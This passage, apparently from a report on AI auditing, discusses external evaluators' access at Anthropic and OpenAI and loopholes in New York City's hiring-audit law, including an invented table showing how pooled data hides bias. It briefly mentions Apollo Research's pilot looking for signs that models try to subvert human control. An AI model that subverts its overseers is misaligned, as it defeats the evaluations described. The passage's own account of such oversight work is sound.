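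The redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least learn whether the findings rest on evidence they cannot see.

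OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

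Under the pilot's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

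In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

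These evaluators look for different things from the lender's auditor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The lender's auditor cares mainly about the versions that assessed applicants. She would learn little about CR-1.1 from a favourable report on a developer, because the developer's evaluators never saw it.

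Both kinds of work depend on the procedures around a model as well as the model, and both are voluntary unless a law requires them. Like the METR and Apollo Research agreements, the contract for the lender's auditor should let her state publicly what the lender withheld and how that limits her conclusions.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

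In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some probably use no such tool. Others may use one but consider it outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, the tool's score must be the only factor, count more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that tells recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law. *Algorithmic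 Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also attributes the law's limited effect to this discretion.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. But an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that its tool was never covered. The ratio is:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

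The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a poor ratio can keep using the tool. The required tests cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could get a perfect score, and so could a tool that picked applicants at random.

Merging data from different jobs can hide discrimination even on characteristics the law covers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* criticises the city's guidance because its example appears to pool applications across positions and employers. These invented figures show how this can happen.

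| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.50 |
| Sales assistant | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 0.93 |

In each job, a woman has half a man's chance of selection. The combined ratio looks fine because most of the women applied for the job that is easier to get, so an auditor who reports only the last row can comply with the guidance and still miss the discrimination.

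In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the challenges they met in auditing hiring systems for bias. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to automate these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also direct experience of it.

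Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the agency had found one. Applicants often don't know that a tool screened them, so the agency can't rely on complaints to find the violations it misses.

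Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better checks should catch more employers that the law plainly covers, but they would do less about employers that interpret its definitions to exclude themselves. The law's scope does not appear to have changed since the review.

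The AI Act leaves less room for that, because a human reviewer does not take a credit system out of the high-risk class. Providers may exempt some listed systems they judge to pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow preparatory task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the lender could not use it for CR-1.1, but other firms will make that judgment about their own products.
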